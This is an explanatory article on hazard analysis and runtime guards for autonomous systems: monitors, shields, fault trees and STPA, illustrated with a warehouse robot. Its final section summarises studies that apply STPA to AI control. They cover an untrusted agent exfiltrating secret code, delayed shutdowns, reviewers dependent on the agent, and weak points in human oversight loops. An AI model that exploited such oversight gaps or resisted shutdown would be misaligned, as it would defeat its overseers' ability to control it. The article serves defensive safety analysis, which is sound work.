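# Keeping autonomous systems out of unacceptable states: hazard analysis, monitors, shields and constraints

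## What counts as an unacceptable state, and what a guard does

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some stretch of time without a person approving each one. Examples include a delivery robot, a self-driving car, an aircraft under automatic control, and a software agent that reads mail and files documents. The methods for keeping such systems out of situations that nobody will accept come from two traditions. Safety engineers study how accidents happen and design against them. Computer scientists and control theorists describe the system mathematically, write down what must never happen, and then try to prove that it won't or prevent it. The two traditions differ more in vocabulary than in aims, and some robot projects now use the results of one directly in the other.

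### A robot with an arm

An imaginary warehouse robot has a jointed arm that takes boxes off shelves and a wheeled platform that carries the arm and drives the boxes elsewhere. The platform must never travel fast with the arm extended, because an arm that sticks out past the platform's edge could hit a person, and its weight makes the robot easier to tip over. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, works through the same rule for a real factory robot built by the German company Kuka. An earlier hazard analysis of that robot had produced thirteen rules, seven of which a separate safety component could handle.

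A loss is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) include injury, property damage, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. In the warehouse, a loss could be a worker's broken ribs. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. The robot moving fast with its arm out is a hazard, even though it injures no one in an empty aisle. The distinction matters because designers can control the robot but have very little control over who walks round the corner. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind or the location of the nearby city but can control whether the plant releases radioactive material.

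They also warn against two easy mistakes in listing hazards. The first is to list a cause, such as "brake failure". An analyst who starts from the brakes will tend to overlook other routes to the same state, such as a wrong speed reading or a command that extends the arm a second too early. The second is to list "the robot is moving". Most collisions require movement, but the robot also has to move to do its job.

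A prohibited state is a hazard defined precisely enough to determine whether any given state falls under it. *SMOF* (Masson, 2016), a talk on a safety-monitoring framework of that name, gives a rule that the arm must be folded or the speed v must be below a limit V₀. A state is prohibited when neither condition holds. Applying the rule requires deciding what counts as folded. The model of the Kuka robot counts the arm as extended once it reaches beyond the platform, so an arm raised straight up would count as folded and be allowed at any speed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the risk of tipping, which can't be determined from the formula.

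A trace is the ordered record of a system's events or states up to a given moment. Suppose the warehouse robot must not exceed 1.0 metre per second with its arm extended (this and the robot's other numbers are illustrative). One trace might be 0.6 with the arm folded, then 0.9 folded, 1.1 folded and 1.1 extended. Only the last entry is prohibited. In another trace, the arm extends before the platform speeds up. Both traces end in the same prohibited state. The advantage of writing rules about states is that one rule covers every order of events that leads to a prohibited state, including orders nobody thought of.

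A safety component that reacts only when the speed reaches the limit of 1.0 metre per second reacts too late. Suppose the platform can gain at most 1 metre per second every second, the component measures the speed every tenth of a second, and the brakes need another tenth of a second to take effect. The speed may cross a threshold just after one measurement and rise by up to 0.2 metres per second before the brakes take effect. The threshold therefore has to be 0.8 metres per second. The possible states then fall into six groups.

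| Speed of the platform | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 m/s | safe | safe |
| From 0.8 to just under 1.0 m/s | warning | warning |
| 1.0 m/s or more | warning | prohibited |

A warning state is one from which a single step can reach a prohibited state, so something has to intervene. The fast robot with a folded arm is in a warning state because one arm movement can take it into a prohibited state. The robot inside the margin with a folded arm is also in a warning state, since its speed and arm position can both change within one step. Masson's thesis sorts the Kuka robot's states in the same way but calls prohibited states "catastrophic".

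Warning states still leave a way out, but some states do not. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it obeys the rule "never touch the wall", but even with very good brakes it would need something like a hundred metres to stop. The car is in a doomed state, which is not yet prohibited but from which no available action is guaranteed to avoid a prohibited one. Which states are doomed depends on the machine as well as the rule, so with better brakes some of them would no longer be doomed. A guard that checks only whether the rule holds at this instant will let the car enter any doomed state.

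### When the order of events matters

Some rules about the order of events can be written as rules about single states if the state records which events have happened. For example, an office program that drafts a report must not send it before a manager has approved it. The state can include two yes-or-no entries, "approved" and "sent", which both start at no. The prohibited state is then "sent but not approved". A trace passes through this state exactly when the program sends the report before it is approved, even if the manager approves it later.

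*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses the same construction for a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton is a diagram of two states, joined by arrows for the permitted steps. The program starts in "no file read", where it may do anything. Reading a file moves it to "file read", which has an arrow for every kind of step except sending. If the program then tries to send, there is no arrow to follow, so the enforcement mechanism stops it.

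The designer decides how much history the guard keeps. If somebody edits the report after the approval, "approved" should probably go back to no, and if the designer forgets this, the guard will correctly enforce the wrong rule. A few rules would need a memory that grows without limit, such as Schneider's example of a variable that must always equal the sum of its own earlier values, though he sees no reason to expect practical rules to be like that. Defining "send" causes more trouble, because a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and the guard works only if its definition covers them all.

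### "Never" and "eventually"

All the rules so far have the form "this never happens". Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, and any violation of it shows up in a finite trace. "Every approved report eventually goes out" is a different kind of rule. An approved report that hasn't gone out yet might still go out later, so no finite trace can show that the rule was broken, and a guard that works by stopping actions cannot enforce it. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A guard can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

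Adding a deadline formally turns an "eventually" rule into a "never" rule, such as never letting more than an hour pass between approval and sending. But a guard that can only halt the program still cannot enforce this rule, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Rules about leaks can be even harder to enforce. Whether an output reveals a secret may depend on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and no single trace contains that information. Guards against leaks therefore enforce a stricter and cruder rule, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file.

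A system can satisfy "never" rules by doing nothing. A warehouse robot with its brakes locked on, for example, will never travel fast with its arm out. Designers therefore have to specify permissiveness separately, meaning how much of its useful behaviour a system keeps once the guard is in place. LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory behind SMOF, treats permissiveness as a second requirement alongside safety. In its *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a mobile robot must always be able to reach "states where its speed is non-zero".

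### Before the system runs, and while it runs

A guard is anything designers add to keep a system out of its prohibited states. Some guards work at design time, before the system runs.

Engineers can remove the path to the prohibited state. A mechanical latch could hold the arm down whenever the wheels turn quickly. A motor too weak to push the platform past 0.8 metres per second would do as well, if the warehouse can live with a slow robot. Or they can leave the hardware alone and restrict the actions, so that the controller has no way to issue "extend" above a certain speed. All of these are constraints: limits built into the design or the controller that put certain actions or states beyond the reach of any command. (Leveson and Thomas use the word more broadly, for any condition that has to hold if the system is to stay out of a hazard, whatever enforces it.)

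The remaining option at design time is to prove that no path leads to an unacceptable state. Schneider notes that a program needs no guard while it runs if analysis shows that it cannot break the rule. But the proof is usually about a model. Masson reports on work that used model checking, an exhaustive search through a model's states, to examine every decision an autonomous system could make. The search could establish that the system never deliberately heads for an unsafe situation, but not that it never ends up in one, because the surroundings can change in ways the model leaves out.

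A monitor is a component that observes the running system and judges whether it is breaking a rule or is about to. A monitor that cannot intervene can only raise an alarm. One with some control over the system can also block actions, as Schneider's mechanism does when it checks each step against the automaton before the program takes it. A shield goes further. It is a guard computed from a model and a rule, and it removes or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. For example, while the platform is moving fast, the shield removes "extend" from the robot's list of options and leaves the others. A guard can also take over by handing the machine to a fallback controller that is simpler than the main one and better verified.

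How a guard intervenes needs as much thought as when it intervenes. According to Masson, shutting the robot down is the main response available in most cases, but it can be the wrong one. She cites an analysis in which most accidents between people and robots involved a robot crushing a person against an object. Cutting the power at that moment leaves the person pinned.

### Why guards at runtime have gained weight

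In a tutorial on guards for aircraft, vehicles and similar machines, Hobbs and colleagues list several reasons why guards have spread. Autonomous machines have moved from remote sites to places with people in them. Developers want to update complicated software often without repeating a costly verification each time. Onboard computers have become fast enough to work out where a machine could go next while it is moving.

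Learned controllers are especially hard to verify. A neural network's behavior depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, and the network has too many possible inputs to check one at a time. Proofs about such networks exist, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Testing isn't enough where the standard is strict. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log that many. Agents built on language models are even harder to verify, because their inputs can include any text in a web page or an email, and the same request can produce different actions on different days.

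A runtime guard avoids part of this problem. It needs only the current state and the proposed action, not how the controller chose that action. Checking the guard therefore gets no harder as the controller grows, and a new version of the controller does not require a new check. But the guarantee depends on a model of the machine, and it no longer holds when the machine strays far from that model. Hobbs and colleagues also do not offer the guard as a substitute for having some confidence in the controller itself. For software agents, even writing down the state is difficult, because an inbox has no equation of motion as a cart does.

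### Origins and order of work

The ideas come from separate fields and took about fifty years to accumulate. H. Watson and A. Mearns at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of causes, for the Minuteman missile. Ericson (1999) dates its origin to 1961, and a Boeing guide to the technique gives 1962. In 1987, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published their theory of supervisory control, which uses a model of a machine to compute which events to disable. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which backs up a more complex controller with a simple, trusted one, in the 1990s. Schneider's paper appeared in February 2000. STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts, grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT in the 2000s, and Masson credits a 2010 publication with introducing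 it. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015.

Analysts first look for sequences of events that could end in a loss. They may draw fault trees, apply STPA or have a computer search a model, and they disagree about which method finds more. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most safety-engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about causes that are no longer complete; she is also the main developer of the alternative. The analysts then turn the hazards they find into rules exact enough for a machine to check. Next, engineers build the guard, whose form depends on whether the system picks from a short list of actions, moves through physical space or calls software tools. Someone must then decide whether the guard is good enough to rely on, which means testing the guard as well as the system it protects.

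## Fault trees, event trees and failure-mode tables

A fault tree starts from one event that must not happen, the top event, and works backward to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The standard procedure is in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an update of the handbook that Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US nuclear regulator.

The analyst first describes the top event exactly, including the conditions under which it counts as a fault, and then looks for its immediate causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. The analyst then looks for the immediate causes of each cause, and continues until the branches reach basic events, which are faults that the analyst does not break down further, often because failure data exist at that level but not below it.

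NASA advises analysts building a fault tree to "think small", which means tracing each event to its immediate cause. Suppose unit D should pass a signal to unit E, and the top event is that E receives no signal. The immediate cause is that D has no output. An analyst who skips to "D receives no input" misses the case in which D receives its input but is broken. Another rule is that analysts may not assume miracles. If a fault would spread through a component that is working normally, the analyst may not assume that the component will happen to break in time to stop it.

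The finished tree is a logical formula, which software can expand into minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were missing. If a set contains only one event, a single fault can cause the accident.

### A fault tree for the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot has a planner, the program that decides when to drive and when to move the arm. It also has an interlock, a separate device that applies the brakes if the platform picks up speed while the arm is extended. The top event is that the platform reaches 1.0 metre per second with its arm extended. This happens only if the planner commands fast travel with the arm extended (C) and the interlock fails to stop it. The interlock fails if its arm sensor wrongly reads "folded" (S) or if the brake controller has failed (B).

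top event = C AND (S OR B) = (C AND S) OR (C AND B)

The two minimal cut sets are therefore {C, S} and {C, B}. The following numbers are illustrative, like the robot's speeds. The planner gives the bad command at a rate of 0.001 per hour, or once in a thousand hours. At the moment the robot needs its interlock, the sensor is wrong with probability 0.001 and the brake controller has failed with probability 0.0001. The analyst multiplies within each cut set and adds the results:

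0.001 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000011 per hour

That is 1.1 in a million per hour, or about once in a hundred years for a robot that runs continuously. In a warehouse with a hundred such robots, it would happen about once a year on average. The sum slightly overcounts because both interlock faults could be present at once, but NASA accepts this approximation as long as the basic probabilities stay below about 0.1.

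C is a rate, but S and B must be probabilities, because multiplying two rates would give an answer in "per hour per hour". Engineers call an event like C an initiator and events like S and B enablers. *An introduction to fault tree analysis* lists the theory of initiators and enablers among the later enhancements of the method.

The sensor's failure probability of 0.001 can be calculated from a failure rate. Suppose the sensor fails at a rate of 0.0001 per hour and a technician checks it every 20 hours. A fault remains undetected until the next check, which is 10 hours later on average. The chance that the sensor is broken at a random moment is then 0.0001 × 10, or 0.001. NASA gives the general formula as half the failure rate times the interval between checks.

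### When one fault defeats two protections

Now suppose that, to save money, the planner and the interlock share one arm sensor. If the sensor sticks at "folded" while the arm is extended, the planner commands fast travel and the interlock allows it. The sensor fault both causes the bad command and disables the protection against it, so it is a cut set by itself.

| Minimal cut set | Separate sensors, per hour | Shared sensor, per hour |
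|---|---|---|
| Bad command and interlock's sensor wrong | 0.000001 | no longer minimal |
| Bad command and brake controller failed | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Arm sensor fails | not a cut set | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.0000011 | 0.0001001 |

The rate rises about ninetyfold, from once a century to a little more often than once every fourteen months, even though no part has become less reliable. This assumes that the robot drives off with its arm out soon after the sensor sticks, which seems likely for a busy robot that relies on its sensor. The original calculation multiplied two small numbers, which is valid only if the two faults are independent.

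A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several protections that the designers assumed to be independent. *Fault Tree Analysis*, by Ruijters and Stoelinga, gives the example of a computer with two processors, either of which can do the work. A single power supply feeds both, so its failure stops the computer and appears as the same basic event under both branches of the AND gate. The analyst must give the supply the same name in both places. Entering it as "power supply 1" and "power supply 2" would treat it as two independent supplies and make the computed probability of failure too low.

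NASA reserves the term "common cause" for shared causes of failure that, unlike shared parts, are not visible on a wiring diagram. Examples include a design flaw in every unit of one model, valves that the same crew installed backwards, and vibration that shakes several components loose. In NASA's illustration, three redundant components each have a failure probability of one in a thousand. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is one in a billion. If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three, that probability rises to one in a hundred thousand, which is 10,000 times higher.

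The same arithmetic applies to the robot after the designers give the interlock its own sensor again. If the second sensor is the same model as the first and 1 per cent of sensor failures hit both, the rate of joint failures is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million per hour. That nearly doubles the original total, to 2.1 in a million. A different kind of sensor, such as a switch that the arm presses when it is down, would share fewer causes of failure with the first. The 1 per cent is the hardest number to estimate, and NASA says analysts often put in a deliberately high value and look for better data only if the result depends on it.

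### When the order of the faults matters

AND and OR gates ignore the order of faults, so in an ordinary fault tree the top event depends only on which faults have occurred. NASA gives the example of a machine with a main unit, a spare and a switch that brings in the spare. If the switch breaks first, the machine stops when the main unit fails, even though the spare still works. If the main unit fails first, the spare is already running when the switch breaks, so the machine keeps working. An ordinary AND gate over "main unit fails" and "switch fails" counts both sequences as failures of the machine.

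Order also matters in the robot's tree, though the phrase "at the moment the robot needs its interlock" obscures this. Over the 20 hours between two checks, the chance of a bad command is about 0.02 and the chance of a sensor fault is about 0.002. An AND gate multiplies these to give 40 in a million. But if the bad command comes while the sensor still works, the interlock brakes and prevents harm. Only cases in which the sensor fails first count, and over a short interval these are half of the cases in which both faults occur. That leaves 20 in a million over 20 hours, or one in a million per hour, which matches the earlier result for {C, S}. The factor of one half in NASA's formula for checked components makes the same correction for order.

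Such shortcuts don't exist for every system, so dynamic fault trees add gates that depend on sequence. The output of a priority AND gate occurs only if its inputs occur in a stated order. A functional dependency gate has a trigger, such as a power cut, that forces other basic events to occur with it. A spare gate models spare parts, including those that do not wear in standby and those that two machines share.

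To get numbers from a dynamic tree, a program converts it into a Markov chain, which lists the system's possible conditions and the rate of each step from one condition to another. For ten parts that either work or have failed, the list has 1,024 conditions, or almost ten million if the order of every failure matters. Analysts therefore use dynamic gates only in the branches that need them.

The order in which faults occur also affects what a cut set means. NASA treats a cut set as enough to cause the top event. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) calls it a necessary but not sufficient condition. The weaker reading is safer for machines that react to their own faults, because the same two faults may cause the top event in one order but not the other.

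### Working forward from a fault

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst picks an initiating event and follows what could happen next, with two branches at each protection, one where it works and one where it fails. For the robot, the initiating event could be the bad command, which occurs at a rate of 0.001 per hour. The interlock brakes in 9,989 cases out of 10,000, and in the other 11 the robot enters the prohibited state. If somebody is within reach of the arm one time in ten, injuries occur at a rate of about 0.11 per million hours.

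Each probability along a branch depends on the events before it. The "one in ten" has to be the chance that someone is nearby when the planner has already gone wrong. If planners tend to go wrong when people crowd round the robot, one in ten is too low. Large studies use fault trees to calculate the chance that each protection in an event tree fails. According to NASA, such a study of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

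Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) also works forward, but starts from components. The team lists every part, the ways each part can fail, and what each failure does to the whole system. In NASA's example, two amplifiers work in parallel, and each fails with probability one in a thousand. Assuming that either failure brings down the system gives an estimated system failure probability of two in a thousand. But in 90 per cent of failures, one amplifier goes dead and the other keeps working. The analysis counts only the remaining 10 per cent, mostly short circuits and unexplained faults, as system failures, which lowers the estimate to two in ten thousand.

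An FMEA considers one fault at a time. For the robot with separate sensors, the team would find that neither a wrong reading from the interlock's sensor nor a dead brake controller causes an accident by itself, so the table would miss both cut sets. But the team would eventually consider the catch that holds the arm down. If the catch breaks while the platform is moving fast, the arm swings out and the robot enters the prohibited state before the interlock can slow it, even though the planner and interlock both work correctly. The tree above has no branch for this. If the catch breaks once in 100,000 hours, this omission is about nine times as large as everything included in the tree. NASA recommends using an FMEA to check a fault tree in this way, but warns against building a tree by joining several FMEAs, because they do not show how the faults combine.

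HAZOP (hazard and operability study) came from the chemical industry. A team divides the system into sections and pairs a guide word such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse" with a quantity such as flow or pressure. For each resulting deviation, the team works out the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. For a robot, the natural unit is a function, such as "fold the arm before driving fast", and guide words about timing are worth adding. Here "no" means that the arm stays out, and "later" means that it folds only after the platform has picked up speed. Both can lead to the prohibited state of driving fast with the arm out, and the team can consider them without assuming that any part has broken.

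*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes a Korean project that used three of these methods on the software of a reactor protection system. An FMEA of the system identified the dangerous outcomes, above all a missing shutdown signal. A HAZOP team then went through the software module by module. For the module that detects low coolant flow, the team considered a sensor value below the physical minimum. The module handled this value properly, but only after running all its other logic, so the team suggested checking for it first. The engineers used fault trees to trace errors inside the modules that looked most suspect.

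### What the numbers are good for

A fault tree is most dependable for ranking the contributors to the top event. In the robot with separate sensors, the cut set with the sensor accounts for 91 per cent of the total. Halving the brake controller's failures would lower the rate by less than 5 per cent. Checking the sensor every 10 hours instead of every 20 would lower it by 45 per cent and take only some of a technician's time. NASA reports that often only 10 to 20 per cent of the basic events contribute significantly to the top event.

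The absolute figures deserve less trust. NASA reprints sample data from the Space Shuttle's risk assessment, including the rate at which a burst disk (a seal made to give way under pressure) leaks. The entry records no failures, but the analysts still assigned a rate, with a range whose upper end is 225 times its lower end. The wide range honestly reflects how little they knew, but anyone who quotes only the single number for the whole tree leaves that uncertainty out.

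### Faults without a failure rate

The probability calculations used in fault trees are a poor fit for software. Teikari argues that a program is deterministic, so it is either correct or incorrect, and engineers would fix any part they knew was incorrect. Teikari's method for software therefore keeps the logic of fault trees and omits the probabilities. This goes a little too far, because a faulty program fails only on certain inputs, and those inputs occur with some frequency. But engineers can't list those inputs to estimate their frequency until they have found the fault.

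Wrong requirements are even harder to capture in a fault tree. If "folded" includes an arm raised straight up, as in the Kuka model, the robot could tip over in a bend while the planner and the interlock both work as specified. An analyst who looks only for failed parts would find no basic events to enter in the tree.

A learned component's error rate measured in one place may not hold in another. NASA wants a failure rate to match the component's actual use and surroundings, and ranks the component's own record in service as the best evidence. If a camera and a neural network replace the arm sensor, the network's error rate depends on the lighting, the dust and the colour of the boxes, and retraining the network makes its old record doubtful. Its errors also come in clusters. Glare that causes an error once will probably cause one every time the robot passes the same window, so a constant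 failure rate is the wrong model.

Defenders of fault trees reply that the method can handle such causes, because analysts can enter them as basic events. NASA's definition of a fault includes human and software errors. It also includes command faults, in which a component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, such as a warhead's arming device that closes early because it received a false signal. The planner's bad command is a command fault that requires no broken part, and it appears in both cut sets of the robot's tree.

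The reply works quite well for that command. Suppose nobody knows how often the planner gives it. The command appears in both cut sets, so the sensor matters ten times as much as the brake controller whatever the rate is, and the engineers know where to spend their effort. But without the rate, they don't know whether to expect the accident once a century or once a year, so they can't say whether the robot is safe enough to use.

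The reply is of little use for the wrong definition of "folded". An analyst could enter "the definition is wrong" under both the planner and the interlock, which would make it a cut set by itself. But the definition has no failure rate, and anyone who knows exactly what is wrong with it will correct it instead of estimating its probability. A vaguer entry, such as "some requirement is wrong", would belong in every fault tree and so would be no help.

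An analyst also has to think of a cause before entering it. Song (2012), in *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, considers finding the contributing events perhaps the most important step in building a tree, but notes that there is no uniform method for modelling the system at this step, so the result usually depends on what the experts know. NASA says that a tree covers only the faults the analyst judges realistic. Its handbook generally leaves out wrong actions, as opposed to forgotten steps, because nobody can list everything a person might do wrong. A planner that composes its own sequences of actions presents the same difficulty.

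Feedback is hard to represent in a fault tree for a related reason. A controller acts on its sensors, and its actions change what the sensors read next. A tree that followed this loop would list the controller's failure as a cause of itself. NASA's standard rule is to cut the loop, so that when a branch reaches a signal from another system, the tree includes only that system's internal faults. Dynamic gates can restore the loop only where one system's failure causes the other to fail. But a platform may also surge and brake more and more violently because each correction arrives slightly too late, and in that case neither system has an internal fault to enter in the tree.

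## STPA: looking for unsafe control rather than broken parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the feedback loops that a fault tree has to cut. Its underlying accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem, in which a loss occurs when the people or components in control don't keep the system within limits. This can happen because a part breaks, but it can also happen when every part works as specified.

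Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software's requirements did not mention this signal, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. Its engineers had set it to start early to spread the load on the processor. In their account, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

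A guard can also contribute to such an accident. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in flight, so software blocks them until the aircraft appears to be on the ground. When a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software kept the reversers blocked, as specified. The pilots expected the reversers to open and raised the engine power to stop sooner, but the added power drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

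Studying parts one at a time will miss causes of accidents that arise only when the parts work together. A car-rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the devices disabled them all, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Testing a car by itself would have revealed no fault. STAMP still counts broken parts as causes, so an STPA has to look for them too.

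### From losses to a control diagram

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides the analysis into four steps, starting with losses and hazards. In the warehouse robot example, the loss is an injury to a worker. One hazard is the prohibited state from the fault tree, fast travel with the arm extended. Another is standing in an escape route during a fire alarm.

The analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, used here in the handbook's broad sense of a condition that must hold. For example, the platform must stay below 1.0 metre per second whenever the arm is extended. They can add a constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway, such as a requirement to detect it and brake. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards and advises against using the word "unsafe" in them. A hazard such as "the robot moves unsafely" doesn't name a state that anyone could prevent.

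In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. For the robot, the diagram contains the following controllers.

| Controller | Commands it can give | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse supervisor | assign an order, restart the robot | finished orders, fault messages |
| Planner | "drive fast", "drive slowly", "stop", "extend", "fold" | arm position, speed |
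| Interlock | apply the brakes | arm position from its own sensor, speed |

Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. The supervisor's is a mental model, and the planner's is a set of stored values such as "arm: folded". The analysts use each controller's duties to work out what feedback it needs. For example, the planner is allowed to drive fast only when the arm is folded, so it has to store whether the arm is folded, and a sensor has to supply that information.

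Missing feedback can cause failures that seem to come from a weak component. At the University of Graz, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator's software did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Better software would remove the cause of the problem, which stronger pedals would have hidden.

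An arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can send a command. The command may arrive late, and the recipient may not follow it.

### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst identifies when each command would lead to a hazard. The handbook distinguishes four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the command "drive fast", which stays in force until the planner withdraws it.

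| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not give "drive fast" when the robot is in an escape route and the alarm sounds | escape route blocked |
| Given | The planner gives "drive fast" while the arm is extended | fast with arm out |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The planner gives "drive fast" before the arm has finished folding | fast with arm out |
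| Stopped too soon or held too long | The planner keeps "drive fast" in force after the arm has begun to extend | fast with arm out |

The row about the escape route matters for guard design because a guard that blocks "drive fast" whenever it lacks information would satisfy the arm rule but could still leave the robot in people's way during a fire.

Each entry must give the robot's actual state, not the state the planner has recorded. The last step covers why the two might differ. Existing safeguards are not a reason to remove an entry. The interlock might brake in time, but STPA is a worst-case method, and nobody would want the planner to give the command even with a good interlock in place.

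Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the situations themselves. A team that never considers a fire alarm will leave the top row blank, and nothing in the method will show that an entry is missing.

### Why a command goes wrong

In the last step, the analysts write loss scenarios. Some of these explain why a controller gives an unsafe command. The controller may have failed physically, its decision rules may be wrong, another controller may have sent it a bad instruction, or its process model may not match reality.

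A mismatch can arise in the robot without any failure. Suppose a dip in the power supply restarts the robot while its arm is reaching into a shelf. The planner's stored value for the arm resets to "folded", because the robot normally starts the day with its arm folded. The arm sensor sends a message only when the arm changes position, to limit traffic on the robot's internal network. The arm does not move during the restart, so the sensor sends nothing. When the planner then receives an order, it uses the stored value and commands "drive fast".

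The interlock has its own sensor, but it will not brake the robot if the same power dip restarts it and its designers chose the same starting value and the same kind of sensor message. The robot is then in the prohibited state, although every part has met its specification. The sensors reported every change, both programs started from the values their designers had chosen, and the wheels carried out the command.

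The analysts can turn this scenario into a written constraint:

*After any restart, the planner must treat the arm's position as unknown, and must not give "drive fast" until it has received a reading, taken since the restart, that shows the arm folded.*

The interlock needs a matching rule that makes it treat the arm as extended until its own sensor has reported. Engineers could later build a monitor from either rule. The rules also reveal a gap in the design. A sensor that reports only changes may never send the reading they require, so the planner and the interlock need a way to request the current position.

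The new constraint can conflict with another one. If the sensor has failed, the planner will never give the "drive fast" command, even when the robot is in an escape route. The designers could let the robot leave at just under 0.8 metres per second, which is safe with the arm in either position, and check whether that clears the route soon enough.

Other loss scenarios start from a correct command that the machine does not carry out properly. Suppose the platform is travelling at 1.5 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The planner withdraws "drive fast" and orders the platform to slow down. It waits one second for the speed to fall to 0.5 metres per second, then extends the arm. If a busy network delays the order by 0.6 seconds, the platform is still travelling at 1.1 metres per second when the arm goes out. The planner assumed that its earlier command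 had taken effect, which Leveson and Thomas describe as a common flaw in controllers. The remedy is to make the planner check the measured speed before it extends the arm.

This group also includes a loaded platform that rolls down a ramp by itself, and the broken catch that lets the arm swing out. To cover attacks, analysts also ask how an adversary could forge, block or delay each signal. The handbook warns against listing single causes such as "sensor fails" without the scenario they belong to, because that reduces the step to a failure-mode table.

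### How a loss scenario differs from a cut set

The fault tree stopped at the planner's bad command, which was a basic event. The restart scenario explains why the planner gives that command. The scenario depends on the order of events and on an outdated stored value, neither of which appears in a cut set such as {C, S}. It has no probability attached, but it leads to a constraint that engineers can apply without knowing how often the power dips.

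A fault tree can include the restart once somebody has thought of it. If the power dips once in 1,000 hours and the arm is extended a tenth of the time, the robot restarts with its arm out at a rate of 0.0001 per hour. The restart misleads both the planner and the interlock, so it is a cut set by itself. The shared arm sensor is also one, and the restart adds about as much to the total as the sensor does. An analyst could therefore use STPA to find the restart and a fault tree to judge how urgent it is.

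### Applications to AI systems

Learned controllers make the last step harder, because nobody wrote down the rules they use to choose commands. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It notes that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need to be reinterpreted for a trained network. Three studies of advanced AI largely avoid this difficulty by analysing the people and software around the network rather than the network's inner workings.

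Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, modelled a company that uses a language-model agent for its own research, where nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The setting comes from a safety argument that Korbak and colleagues sketched in 2025. The analysis focuses on the danger that the agent sends secret code out of the company. Mylius worked from a list of 18 hazards and traced four unsafe control actions to possible causes.

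In one of the resulting scenarios, staff detect a leak but delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish the research and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the software issues a reset command that does not fully take effect, and no feedback confirms the result. This resembles the robot's restart, except that here a bug causes the mismatch. In a third, a human reviewer's judgement is less independent of the agent than the designers assumed.

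Mylius had no access to a real company's system, so nobody has compared the diagram with actual practice. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but there is little evidence for this. The study compares its results with the earlier sketch, which Korbak and colleagues did not intend to be exhaustive. It reports no second analysis of the same scenario by another method. Mylius grants that other systematic methods might reach similar results.

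*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) is a later, more general study. It models a single loop in which people control a system containing AI while it is in operation, and lists ways the AI could undermine each part of that loop. People may overestimate or underestimate what the system can do, or fail to notice that an update has changed its behaviour. They may react too slowly to a fast system. They may depend on it so much that they are unwilling to switch it off, or they may relax a rule because no accident has happened yet.

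The result is a table of prompts that analysts can use like the guide words in a HAZOP study. Every row lists its hazard as a violation of "safety constraint X", a placeholder that analysts must replace with the actual hazard. The group tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. They found, for instance, that supervisors might miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples, or that adding a search term might make detection worse overall. The group found the table easy to apply, but that may be because they wrote it.

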